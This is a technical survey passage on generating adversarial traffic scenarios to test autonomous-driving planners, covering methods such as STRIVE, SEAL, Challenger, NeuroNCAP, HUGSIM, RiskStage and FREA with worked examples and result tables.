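STRIVE, a method by Rempe and colleagues, uses a traffic model trained on nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second drives. The model takes a map and two seconds of every vehicle's motion, and generates the next six seconds. It represents each vehicle's future by a latent vector $z$, a short list of numbers. Changing the van's vector might make the van pull out slowly instead of staying parked.

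One part of the model, the learned prior, estimates how probable each vector is, given the map and the recent motion. Another part, the decoder, turns the vectors into accelerations and passes them through a bicycle model. STRIVE searches over the vectors of all the vehicles together, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{prior} + \mathcal{L}_{init} + \mathcal{L}_{coll}$$

The first term falls as another vehicle approaches the ego vehicle. The second penalises improbable vectors, the third penalises moving far from the recorded scene, and the last penalises leaving the road or hitting a vehicle other than the ego vehicle.

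The first two terms pull the van in opposite directions. The collision term draws it into the ego vehicle's lane by the shortest route, whereas the prior favours leaving it parked, since parked vehicles usually stay where they are. Suppose a search can choose between three motions, with these invented costs:

| Van's motion | Collision cost | Improbability | Total, prior weight 0 | Total, prior weight 1 | Total, prior weight 10 |
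|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | **9** |
| Pulls out at an ordinary speed, but too late | 3 | 1 | 3 | **4** | 13 |
| Swerves into the ego vehicle's side | 0 | 8 | **0** | 8 | 80 |

Staying parked has a total of 9 at every weight because its improbability is zero. The lowest total is 0 with no prior (the van swerves), 4 with a weight of 1 (it pulls out too late) and 9 with a weight of 10 (it stays parked). Only a weight of 1 gives a dangerous motion that a driver might plausibly make.

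A single fixed weight is hard to choose in practice. The training data contain no collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found that a strong prior made collisions difficult to produce. They therefore relax the prior for whichever vehicle is closest to hitting the ego vehicle. At a single moment, the prior's weight $\gamma_i$ for vehicle $i$ depends on its distance $d_i$ from the ego vehicle:

$$\delta_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}, \qquad \gamma_i = 1 - \delta_i$$

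If the van's centre is 3 m from the ego vehicle's and a following car's is 8 m away, the weights are 0.007 for the van and 0.993 for the car. The car therefore has to drive normally. The penalty on the van is almost zero, so the van can move in an unusual way, and it is mainly the decoder that keeps its motion plausible. Rempe and colleagues balanced the terms by looking at a small set of generated scenes, so the balance is partly a matter of judgement.

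STRIVE uses gradients without access to the planner's internals. It gives the planner a latent vector too, and adjusts that vector until the ego path generated by the traffic model matches the path the planner chose. STRIVE then computes gradients through this imitation. For the rule-based planner in its tests, the imitated path was on average 1.23 m from the real one.

Unlike AdvSim, STRIVE allows motions that would hit the ego vehicle on its recorded path. It then keeps the other vehicles on their dangerous trajectories and searches for a probable ego path that avoids them all. If it finds none, it discards the scene. Suppose the human driver in the log carried straight on at 10 m/s. AdvSim would reject a van that blocked the lane in front of that driver, whereas STRIVE would keep it if braking or steering round it worked. But the search uses the van's future trajectory, so it may find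 an escape that a driver could not have recognised in time.

Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 eight-second nuScenes sequences and kept those that looked likely to yield a useful collision, fewer than 500. Their rule-based planner, which replans five times a second but can't change lanes, collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes and in 1.2% of the same scenes before they were altered. The check found a solution for 86.8% of those collisions.

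They also built a rival in the spirit of AdvSim, which adjusts one vehicle's accelerations through a bicycle model and has no learned prior. Here the ego vehicle simply replayed its recorded path. The table covers only scenes in which both methods caused a collision:

| Measure | Bicycle model only | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Adversary leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
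| Distance from the most similar recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Collisions with a solution | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The check found a solution for 73.4% of the bicycle model's collisions and 83.5% of STRIVE's. The prior therefore seems to make the adversary's motion gentler and its collisions easier to avoid, at least against an ego vehicle that can't react. Rempe and colleagues didn't run the comparison on the rule-based planner because the bicycle method would have needed several hours per scene. STRIVE takes six or seven minutes per scene with ten vehicles. It assumes perfect perception and moves only cars and trucks.

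### Picking from a list of likely paths

Another way to use recorded traffic, which takes less computation, is to generate plausible futures with a trajectory predictor and choose the most dangerous. CAT (2023) does this by checking which candidate would have hit the ego vehicle in its previous runs. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) uses the same predictor, which generates 32 eight-second paths, and up to five past runs. Both methods need only a record of where the ego vehicle drove.

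SEAL's score also rewards a path that forces the ego vehicle to change what it does. It adds two values:

$$f_{coll} = e^{-d_{min}/8}, \qquad f_{diff} = 1 - e^{-D/8}$$

Here $d_{min}$ is the closest distance between the two vehicles, and $D$ adds up how far the ego vehicle's positions differ from those in its previous run. If the van hits an ego vehicle that hasn't changed its driving, with their centres 3 m apart, the score is 0.69. If the ego vehicle instead brakes and stops with the centres 6 m apart, and $D$ is 16 m, the score is 0.47 + 0.86, or about 1.34, so SEAL would choose the near-miss over the collision. A neural network predicts $d_{min}$ and $D$ for each candidate, so SEAL doesn't have to simulate all 32.

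The adversary follows the chosen path until shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger. A second network then takes over and responds to the ego vehicle by selecting skills, which are one-second pieces of driving such as braking or cutting in. Stoler and colleagues extracted these skills from simulated vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, though they call them human-like. They separated out the skills that led to collisions or near-misses, and the adversary draws on those.

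SEAL was tested on 100 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator. The ego vehicles reached their goal in 60.0% of the unaltered scenes, 31.9% of SEAL's and 29.6% of CAT's. SEAL's scenes were slightly easier than CAT's, but its adversaries' turning, acceleration and road-keeping were 35% closer to those in the recordings. Most of the ego vehicles were driven by small reinforcement-learning policies that often failed even in unaltered scenes, so the results are better evidence about the adversaries than about current driving software.

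*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Waymo recordings and real crashes to train a network that places similar driving behaviours close together. The network first learns from the Waymo recordings, where a behaviour is automatically labelled unsafe if it made the situation more dangerous than staying in the same lane at the same speed would have. It is then refined on surveillance footage of 144 crashes, from which software estimated the paths of 385 road users.

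RCG chooses the van's path by keeping the six candidates that come closest to the ego vehicle and picking the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. The examples of unsafe behaviour come from its stored base scenes, so the crash footage affects the choice only through how the network measures similarity.

Ego vehicles succeeded in 39.1% of scenes when RCG's selection replaced SEAL's, up from 33.2%, and in 39.2% when it replaced CAT's, up from 32.1%. In both cases, the adversaries' acceleration came closer to the recordings, though only slightly for CAT, and their turning barely changed. RCG's scenes contained more near-misses and more collisions in which the ego vehicle hit the adversary. RCG's selection makes the scenes somewhat less difficult but the behaviour more believable, much as a heavier prior does in the van example.

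### Guided diffusion and generated video

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Given pure noise, it can produce a new trajectory in small steps, and given a trajectory with some noise added, it produces a variation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, trained one on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, and used it to alter nuScenes scenes. Challenger picks a background vehicle at random and then works in rounds:

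1. The diffusion model proposes a batch of trajectories.
2. A simulated controller tries to follow each one, using a bicycle model of the vehicle.
3. A score penalises leaving the road and hitting anything, including the ego vehicle, and rewards coming close to the ego vehicle.
4. Challenger copies the better trajectories more often, adds noise, and lets the diffusion model clean them up for the next round.

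The diffusion model has no information about the surrounding road or traffic, so the score has to account for both. For the van, the model generates ordinary ways of moving off, and the score selects the one that squeezes the ego vehicle. Challenger keeps a scene only if the ego vehicle could follow its recorded path safely. It never runs the tested system during the search, which avoids a lot of rendering but prevents it from targeting a particular system's weaknesses.

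A video generator then produces the views from six cameras, using the map and the vehicles' 3D boxes. Xu and colleagues tested four end-to-end systems in open loop. They also generated video of the unaltered scenes, to separate the effect of the generator from that of the new motion. The table shows how often a plan led to a collision within three seconds:

| System | Original video | Generated video, unaltered motion | Generated video, altered motion |
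|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.61% | 0.64% | 6.96% |
| VAD | 0.42% | 0.59% | 9.08% |
| SparseDrive | 0.24% | 0.37% | 2.43% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.17% | 0.40% | 3.65% |

Each rate is a share of individual planning moments, and a scene contains about 40 of them. The generator alone more than doubled DiffusionDrive's rate, but the altered motion had a much larger effect on every system. In one failure, a car overtook on the right, and UniAD didn't give way because it wrongly predicted that the car would turn right.

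In a smaller test on 20 scenes, UniAD's collision rate was 6.17% with the full method, 3.49% without the repeated rounds, and 0.13% without the score. Motion from the diffusion model is therefore rarely dangerous unless something steers it towards the ego vehicle.

*SafeMVDrive* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also generates video from several cameras, but it plans the motion in two stages. It first creates a collision, then changes it into an evasion because video generators render collisions poorly. In the van example, the video would show the van pulling out and the ego vehicle narrowly avoiding it.

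A learned prior doesn't guarantee that a motion is physically possible. The adversary's peak acceleration exceeded 9.43 m/s² in 41.9% of Challenger's scenes and 2.4% of SafeMVDrive's. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took this limit from braking tests.

### From a trajectory to a sensor test

The methods differ in what they start from and what they give the tested system:

| Method | Starting scenes | Sensor data for the altered scene |
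|---|---|---|
| KING | Simulated CARLA traffic | None for AIM-BEV; CARLA's game engine for TransFuser |
| AuthSim | Simulated highway | None |
| STRIVE | nuScenes recordings | None |
| SEAL and RCG | Waymo recordings | Simplified LiDAR readings from MetaDrive |
| Challenger | nuScenes recordings | Video from a generative model |
| SafeMVDrive | Real driving scenes | Video from a generative model |
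| AdvSim | Recorded driving logs | Edited LiDAR data |

A generative model redraws the whole street from a description of its layout, so the shopfronts and the van's paint may not match the recording. Editing a reconstructed scene keeps the recorded appearance and changes only what the new motion affects. AdvSim does this for LiDAR and RiskStage does it for cameras.

Engineers could also render a trajectory from STRIVE or SEAL in a reconstructed scene to make a sensor-level test, but the search would still have chosen the motion without using that sensor data. If the van could pull out along two paths, and only one hid a pedestrian from the cameras, this would not make STRIVE more likely to choose that path. Challenger has the same limitation because it renders its video after the search has finished, whereas AdvSim edits the sensor data at every attempt.

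## What changes when the tested car can react to the danger?

AdvSim takes only one plan from each attempt, so the ego vehicle cannot respond as the van moves. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle does respond, so an adversary on a fixed path may miss it.

### One turn of the loop

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, test camera-based planners in a loop:

1. A neural renderer, trained on a driving log, produces the camera images for the ego vehicle's current position.
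2. The driving system plans a path from these images.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A vehicle model calculates where those commands take the car.

The simulator also moves the other actors and then renders the scene again. It uses a bicycle model like AdvSim's, but for the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's heading changes at a rate of $v\tan\delta/L$, where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. At 10 m/s, with 2.8 m between the axles and the front wheels turned by 3°, the car turns about 11° per second.

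The ego vehicle drives only the beginning of each plan. If the system plans three seconds ahead and replans twice a second, the vehicle follows each plan for only half a second. The system can therefore correct a bad plan quickly, but small errors can also build up. If every plan drifts 10 cm to the left before the next one replaces it, the vehicle is a metre off its intended path after five seconds. Its cameras then record the road from a position that human drivers rarely take, so the system may have had little training on such views.

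### A collision course that misses

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s, and the van comes out of a side street 40 m ahead at 8 m/s. The ego vehicle would reach the crossing point after 4 seconds. The van blocks that point from 3.6 to 4.5 seconds, so they collide. But suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for the first second and then continues at 8 m/s. It covers 9 m in that second and needs another 3.9 seconds for the remaining 31 m, so it arrives after 4.9 seconds, when the van has already cleared the crossing point.

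A miss like this is hard to interpret. The driving system may have detected the van and slowed down for it, or it may have failed to detect the van and avoided it only because it drives a little more slowly than the human did.

A tester can use a trigger to time the adversary's start to the ego vehicle's approach. In *Learning to Collide*, the cyclist set off only once the ego vehicle came within a chosen distance, so the cyclist started later if the ego vehicle was slower. The trigger does not account for what the ego vehicle does after the cyclist sets off. KING accounts for the ego vehicle's response by rerunning the whole scene after each adjustment, which requires many runs.

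Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, let the adversary replan during the drive. HUGSIM first generates a set of paths that the adversary could physically follow. It predicts where the ego vehicle and the other actors will go from their current states, and picks the path $i$ with the lowest cost:

$$\min_t \lVert s^e_t - s^{a(i)}_t \rVert + \lambda\, n_i$$

The first term is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle's predicted positions $s^e_t$ and the adversary's positions $s^{a(i)}_t$. The second penalises the path for each of the $n_i$ other actors it comes too close to. HUGSIM repeats this choice of path as the scene unfolds.

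In the example above, the van is about 21 m from the ego vehicle's path after the first second, and the ego vehicle is 3.9 seconds from the crossing point. At 8 m/s, the van would cross too early. If it slows to an average of 6 m/s, it enters the path after 3.5 seconds and is still there when the ego vehicle arrives. HUGSIM would select that slower path. To weaken the attack, a tester can make the adversary replan less often or choose at random among the best few paths.

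When the van replans, the tested car is less likely to avoid it by luck, but the van also moves differently for each driving system, so two systems no longer face the same test. The cost function also doesn't account for whether a good driver could avoid the collision.

HUGSIM has more than 400 scenarios in four levels of difficulty. Easy scenarios contain mostly static scenes or replayed traffic, medium ones contain ordinary drivers, and hard and extreme ones contain aggressive actors. At each moment, the score is zero if the ego vehicle collides or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on time-to-collision and comfort. HUGSIM averages these scores over the drive and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed, so a car that stops safely for the van but never moves off again scores badly.

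*Latent-WAM++* (2026) tested a recent planner on 436 HUGSIM scenarios, 199 of them hard or extreme. The planner, which had not been trained on HUGSIM, averaged 47.0% route completion and a score of 30.1 out of 100. These averages cover all four levels, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the aggressive actors.

### The same encounter for every planner

NeuroNCAP keeps the adversary's path fixed, so every planner faces the same encounters. It is modeled on the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars. Euro NCAP's collision-avoidance tests set up a situation that ends in a crash unless the car brakes or steers. A car that still hits the obstacle gets partial credit for hitting it at a lower speed.

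Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 of the 150 validation recordings in nuScenes and designed the scenarios by hand. They removed all the moving actors from each recording and put one back as the target. The target had to be an actor that the cameras had recorded closely enough, and from suitable angles, to render well. Pedestrians were never targets because the renderer could handle only rigid objects.

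The target then goes on a collision course. If neither vehicle changes its speed or steering, they collide after about four seconds. There are three types of encounter:

- **Stationary:** the target stands in the ego vehicle's lane, possibly at an odd angle. The ego vehicle can brake or steer round it.
- **Frontal:** an oncoming target has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. Braking only reduces the impact speed, so the ego vehicle has to steer to avoid a crash.
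- **Side:** the target crosses the lane at a right angle. The ego vehicle can brake, or steer slightly and speed past.

NeuroNCAP runs each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the target's position, angle and speed, using the same set of changes for every planner. The planner also receives images from just before the test begins, because it uses earlier frames to judge motion. The results describe average performance over similar encounters, because NeuroNCAP doesn't search for the worst variation.

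A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

$$4 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the relative speed at impact and $v_r$ is what that speed would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. If the ego vehicle approaches a stationary van at 10 m/s and brakes to 4 m/s before hitting it, it scores 2.4. If the van is oncoming and both vehicles travel at 10 m/s, $v_r$ is 20 m/s. An ego vehicle that stops completely is still hit at 10 m/s, so it scores 2.0 and the run counts as a collision.

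### How the planners did

The tests covered two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, with their published weights. UniAD normally corrects its plan in a separate step that pushes the planned positions away from where it predicts other road users will be. VAD has no such step, so Ljungbergh and colleagues added one and tested both planners with and without it.

They also built a simple braking rule for comparison. It uses UniAD's or VAD's detections and keeps a constant speed until an object appears within 2 m to either side of the car's line and less than two seconds of travel ahead. Then it brakes. The table gives collision rates, and the mean score over all three types of encounter:

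| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |
| UniAD without correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |

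The most informative results come from the stationary scenarios, where VAD drove into the obstacle in 96.2% of runs, while a crude rule using VAD's own detections did so in 6.0%. VAD's detections contained the information needed to stop, but its plans didn't reflect it.

The correction step helped most with stationary targets, but it also introduced faults. It doesn't properly account for the size of the ego vehicle, so some corrections were too small and ended in a glancing collision. It also adjusts each planned position separately, so in some runs it pushed later positions to the far side of the target, and the car accelerated into the target.

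The braking rule collides in 68.7% of runs, compared with 50.7% for corrected VAD, but it scores almost as well because it hits things more slowly. The rule also fails in every side encounter, while uncorrected UniAD avoids about a fifth of the side collisions, even though it barely reacts to the frontal targets. Some of these escapes may be luck, since a small change in speed is enough to miss crossing traffic.

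A later planner did better in the frontal encounters. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a frontal score of 2.38, compared with 1.44 for corrected VAD.

### Checking the rendered images

Poor images could also have caused these crashes. In one of two checks, Ljungbergh and colleagues ran the planners on the 14 original recordings, once with the real images and once with rendered ones. With the rendered images, UniAD's average distance from the human driver's position three seconds ahead rose from 1.16 m to 1.24 m, and VAD's rose from 1.01 m to 1.16 m. UniAD's detection score barely changed, from 0.490 to 0.489, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413.

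The second check covered the edited scenes. When targets were 5 to 15 m away, UniAD detected 97% of them in stationary encounters, 83% in frontal ones and 92% in side ones. VAD detected 100%, 96% and 90%, respectively. A detection counted if it overlapped the target or was within 2 m of its centre. At 15 to 25 m in the side encounters, VAD detected only 64% of targets, partly because it covers no more than 15 m to each side.

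These checks and the braking rule's success make it unlikely that the planners crashed into stationary targets because they couldn't detect them in the rendered images. Rendering flaws could still have contributed, because UniAD and VAD plan from learned features as well as detected boxes, and a flaw could affect those features without preventing a detection. Ljungbergh and colleagues also found visible artifacts when objects came very close or the ego vehicle moved far from its recorded path.

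### Traffic that gets out of the way

NeuroNCAP's target follows its path whatever the ego vehicle does. This matches Euro NCAP's procedure, but a real oncoming driver would probably brake or swerve back. The problem grows when a scene contains more vehicles. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that replaying recorded traffic inflates collision rates.

*DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulates reactive traffic in scenes made of Gaussians. It stores the background and each vehicle separately, compresses the vehicles, and adjusts their colours and shadows to the light in the scene. It then places them on the road surface and renders everything together, so a vehicle can take a new path without a new reconstruction. An episode lasts up to 20 seconds, with two plans per second.

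The other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, whose formula for the acceleration $a$ is

$$a = A\,\left(1 - (v/u)^k - (g^*/g)^2\right), \qquad g^* = g_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{AB}}$$

Here $A$ is the vehicle's maximum acceleration, $v$ its speed, $u$ its driver's desired speed, $g$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap closes. The desired gap $g^*$ depends on a minimum distance $g_0$, a time gap $T$ and a comfortable braking rate $B$. The exponent $k$ is a model parameter.

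Suppose a car follows the ego vehicle at 10 m/s with a 15 m gap, and the settings are $A=2$ m/s², $B=3$ m/s², $u=14$ m/s, $g_0=2$ m, $T=1$ s and $k=4$. The following car's desired gap is 12 m, and it accelerates at 0.2 m/s². The ego vehicle then brakes for the van, and its speed falls to 5 m/s while the gap shrinks to 12 m. The desired gap rises to about 22 m, and the following car brakes at about 5.4 m/s², whereas under log replay it would have kept going.

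A second model decides when vehicles change lanes. It rules out any change that would force the vehicle behind to brake too hard.

Drivers who follow these rules rarely cause danger, so DecoupleGS has to add it. In the extreme scenarios, the vehicle ahead may brake suddenly or another may swerve aggressively. UniAD succeeded in 85% of easy episodes, 71% of medium ones, 52% of hard ones and 31% of extreme ones. VAD's success rate fell from 81.5% to 22% over the same range. But the levels also differ in lighting and traffic. Extreme scenes may take place at night with more than 15 vehicles nearby, so these results don't show how much of the fall was due to the dangerous manoeuvres.

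### Does closing the loop change what a search finds?

UniAD and VAD do well in the usual open-loop tests on nuScenes and badly in NeuroNCAP's closed-loop tests. That contrast doesn't isolate the effect of closing the loop, because the scenes also changed from ordinary to dangerous. *Adv3D* (2023) isolates that effect better by running the same search in open and closed loop, then testing both results in closed loop.

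Adv3D changes a vehicle's shape but not its motion. It takes the nearest vehicle ahead and describes its shape with five numbers. Three control the general form, learned from a collection of car, van and pickup models, and two stretch the length and width. Bayesian optimisation tries 100 shapes per scene. For each shape, the program simulates new LiDAR data and scores the driving system's detections, forecasts and comfort. The score leaves out collisions because they are hard to produce on a highway when nobody's behaviour changes, so they would give the search little guidance.

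The tests used 100 highway recordings. In the open-loop search, the ego vehicle stayed on its recorded path. These are the closed-loop results for the first of two driving systems:

| Shape of the vehicle ahead | Detection precision | Average lateral acceleration | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 0.194 m/s² | 0.331 m/s³ |
| Found in open loop | 88.3% | 0.207 m/s² | 0.337 m/s³ |
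| Found in closed loop | 80.1% | 0.265 m/s² | 0.401 m/s³ |

The shapes found by open-loop search had almost no effect once the ego vehicle could move freely, probably because they worked only from the recorded viewpoints. The evidence for the second system is more mixed, since closed-loop search again damaged perception more, but both searches made the driving about equally jerky (0.424 and 0.431 m/s³, up from 0.315).

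In one scene, a tiny city car ahead of the ego vehicle led the system to misjudge a different vehicle behind the ego vehicle and brake hard. All the driving in the table is still gentle compared with a near-collision, so Adv3D is better evidence that letting the tested car react matters when searching for dangerous scenarios than that vehicle shape causes crashes.

### Views the log never recorded

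A car that brakes in a straight line stays close to the recorded path and only reaches each point later, but if it swerves off the path, the simulator has to render views that no camera recorded. In NeuroNCAP's frontal encounters, the car can avoid a crash only by steering, so the planners that respond best there also get the least reliable images.

*UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such a shift. UniSim reconstructs a scene from a single log and renders both camera images and LiDAR data from it. Along each ray, it samples points at distances $t_i$ and gives each a weight $w_i$, which is large near a surface. The LiDAR distance is $\sum_i w_i t_i$. For the camera, UniSim combines the colour features at those points using the same kind of weights, and a second network turns the result into an image. When the van moves, it therefore moves in both sensors' data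 and hides the same things from both, which matters for systems that compare the two. UniSim also learns from many vehicles what a vehicle's unseen side probably looks like.

Yang and colleagues ran a camera-based detector on 24 scenes. Its average precision was 40.9% on real images and 40.2% on images UniSim rendered from the recorded path. When they moved the path 2 m sideways, it fell to 37.0%. With Instant-NGP, an older rendering method, average precision was 22.6% on the recorded path and 18.1% after the shift. UniSim's drop is small, but a full lane change is wider than 2 m, and image quality was already worse at 3 m.

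They also demonstrated closed-loop runs in which an actor cut in or came towards the ego vehicle in its lane, and the ego vehicle changed lanes. They specified the actors' movements by hand and gave no collision rates, so these runs show that the method works but give little evidence about the driving system.

Lane markings often look bent in these new views, because a reconstruction can match all the recorded images and still have the wrong road surface. HUGSIM deals with this by keeping each small patch of road nearly flat. An aggressive actor may also show the ego vehicle any of its sides, so HUGSIM inserts vehicles from a set of more than 100 cars photographed from every side.

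### The price of each attempt

AdvSim takes about three seconds of GPU time per attempt, while Adv3D takes nearly 12 minutes (19.6 GPU hours for 100 attempts). Part of the difference comes from the driving systems and the number of LiDARs, but closed-loop testing also requires rendering new data and running the whole system at every step.

Rendering speed varies widely:

| Renderer | Speed | GPU |
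|---|---|---|
| UniSim, camera | 1.25 images per second | A5000 |
| UniSim, LiDAR | 11.76 sweeps per second | A5000 |
| NeuRAD, the renderer in NeuroNCAP | 2.61 images per second | RTX 3090 |
| HUGSIM | 89 images per second | RTX 3090 |
| DecoupleGS | 45 frames per second | RTX 4090 |

Zhou and colleagues measured NeuRAD and HUGSIM under the same conditions, but the other figures come from different hardware and scenes. For example, Li and colleagues describe DecoupleGS as substantially faster than HUGSIM.

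A 20-second run with six cameras and two plans per second needs 240 images. A search that used all 75 attempts AdvSim allows would need 18,000 images per scene. Rendering them would take about 1.9 hours with NeuRAD and about three and a half minutes with HUGSIM, not counting the time the driving system takes to run.

HUGSIM chooses the adversary's path from predicted positions, so it needs no extra images and avoids the heavy computation of a search. RiskStage, like Challenger, leaves the tested system out of its search. It tests each adversary path against a set of possible ego responses, such as braking or moving sideways, and renders only the scenarios it keeps. Xie and colleagues report that RiskStage takes an average of 112 seconds per valid scenario on one GPU, compared with 1,247 for Challenger and 1,487 for SafeMVDrive.

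## Which collisions count as failures of the tested car?

A search that rewards collisions also finds crashes that no driving system could have prevented and crashes that no real driver would cause. Before blaming the tested system, an engineer has to ask whether the actor's motion was physically possible, whether a real road user might move that way, whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash, and whether it was at fault. The answers often differ. In each scene below, a van that was parked at the kerb collides with an ego vehicle that was travelling at 10 m/s:

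| Scene | Possible? | Plausible? | Avoidable? | Ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van pulls out 30 m ahead, and the ego vehicle never brakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The van slides sideways into the lane 30 m ahead, and the ego vehicle never brakes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The van pulls out 6 m ahead, beside oncoming traffic, and the ego vehicle brakes at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
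| The ego vehicle stops behind the van, which slowly reverses into it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by backing away | No |
| The van chases the ego vehicle and copies every swerve | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the first scene is a clear failure. The second is harder to judge. The system had plenty of room to stop but ignored the obstacle, perhaps only because vans never move sideways in its training data.

Limits on acceleration and steering deal with the first question, and learned models of traffic help with the second. The other two are harder because they depend on what would have happened if the ego vehicle had driven differently.

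### Searching for a way out

When generating a scenario, AdvSim keeps the human driver's recorded path clear so that the collision is avoidable. This takes almost no extra computation, but it guarantees only that path. If the tested car brakes early in a closed-loop test and falls 5 m behind its recorded position, it may have no safe option left.

RiskStage starts from the opposite requirement. Xie and colleagues insert a new vehicle into the reconstructed scene and look for a path on which it hits an ego vehicle that keeps to its recorded motion. They then check whether the ego vehicle could have escaped by driving differently. Each possible response follows the recorded path, but with a change of speed, a sideways shift or both:

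$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \mathbf{r}(s(t)) + d(t)\,\mathbf{n}(s(t))$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the recorded path, $s(t)$ the distance travelled along it, $d(t)$ the sideways shift and $\mathbf{n}$ the sideways direction. The search covers added accelerations of up to 9.43 m/s² in steps of 0.25 m/s², and sideways shifts of up to 15 m in steps of 0.5 m. A response is feasible if it stays on the road, stays within the vehicle's limits, and avoids the adversary and all other traffic.

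For an adversary path $\tau$, the indicator $c(\tau)$ is 1 if the recorded ego motion ends in a collision. The indicator $f(\tau)$ is 1 if there is such a collision and at least one feasible response begins between the adversary's launch and the impact. RiskStage accepts a scenario only if

$$c(\tau) = f(\tau) = 1$$

and the adversary itself stays on the road, moves within its physical limits and hits nobody else.

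The search uses the same indicators to score each path. A path gets a penalty of 0 if it causes an avoidable collision, between 1 and 2 if it misses the ego vehicle, and 3 if it causes a collision with no feasible response. A miss therefore ranks above an unavoidable collision.

RiskStage found at least one valid scenario for 119 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes (79%), compared with 55% for Challenger and 21% for SafeMVDrive.

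In a smaller test, Xie and colleagues made 150 attempts on 50 scenes. They rejected 43 because the adversary broke its own constraints, and only one because the ego vehicle had no feasible response. They then repeated the test with a search for escape routes that ignored road edges and other traffic. This time, 16 of the 107 collisions turned out to have no feasible response, since a route that avoids the adversary may still lead into a parked car.

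### What "solvable" leaves out

RiskStage may find no response that works even when the collision was avoidable, because it tries only one family of responses. Each response makes a single sideways move, so RiskStage doesn't test swerving round the van and returning to the lane before an oncoming car arrives. It also keeps the other traffic on its recorded paths, although a real oncoming driver might slow down and make room.

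RiskStage can also count a scene as solvable when a real driver might not be able to avoid the collision. Suppose the van stops across the lane 8 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. Braking at 9.43 m/s² stops the ego vehicle in 5.3 m, so the scene counts as solvable. A car that needs half a second to react travels 5 m before it brakes, so it would need 10.3 m in total and could not stop in time. RiskStage even allows a response to begin the moment the adversary launches, when a real driver might not yet know where it was heading.

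One way to avoid this kind of foresight is to let another driver attempt the scene. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes a method that restarts the simulator with the altered trajectory and puts an expert driving policy in control of the ego vehicle. If the expert avoids a collision, at least one driver can get through the scene by reacting to events as they happen. A crash doesn't prove that the collision was unavoidable, because a better driver might have succeeded.

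A much simpler rule appears in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026). It examines the last two seconds before impact and calls a collision avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

$$d_{stop} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5, \qquad a = 6.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

At 10 m/s, this distance is 9.2 m. The phrase "at any instant" is a problem. If the van leaves the kerb one second before the crash, the lane was still clear two seconds before it, so the crash counts as avoidable under the rule even though the car had nothing to brake for then. However, *Teach-to-Crash* calls the result only "weak evidence" of a correctable weakness.

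### Learning where escape is still possible

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate whether the ego vehicle can still escape from any given state. This lets the adversary ease off before a crash becomes unavoidable. Their method uses a function $h$ that is −1 while every other vehicle is further away than a chosen distance, and positive as soon as one comes closer. The value of a state $s$ is

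$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_t\, h(s_t)$$

The maximum identifies the worst moment of a drive under the driving policy $\pi$, and the minimum identifies the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If $V^*(s) \le 0$, at least one policy keeps the car at a safe distance throughout the drive. The largest feasible region is the set of all such states.

If a van has stopped across the lane with no room to steer round it, an ego vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and almost 20 m from 14 m/s. At a distance of 15 m, the ego vehicle is therefore inside the region at 10 m/s but outside it at 14 m/s. The learned region also shrinks as the ego vehicle's speed rises.

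Chen and colleagues train a network to learn this region from safe and unsafe drives by several driving programs, because a single program's drives would show only the states from which that program escapes. They then train the adversary by reinforcement learning. While the ego vehicle is inside the region, the adversary earns a reward for creating a conflict. Once the ego vehicle leaves the region, or is about to, the adversary instead learns to let it back in.

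They tested this at intersections in CARLA, with an expert driving program in control of the ego vehicle:

| Adversary | Collision rate | Infeasible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the region | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.3% | 34.9% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% |

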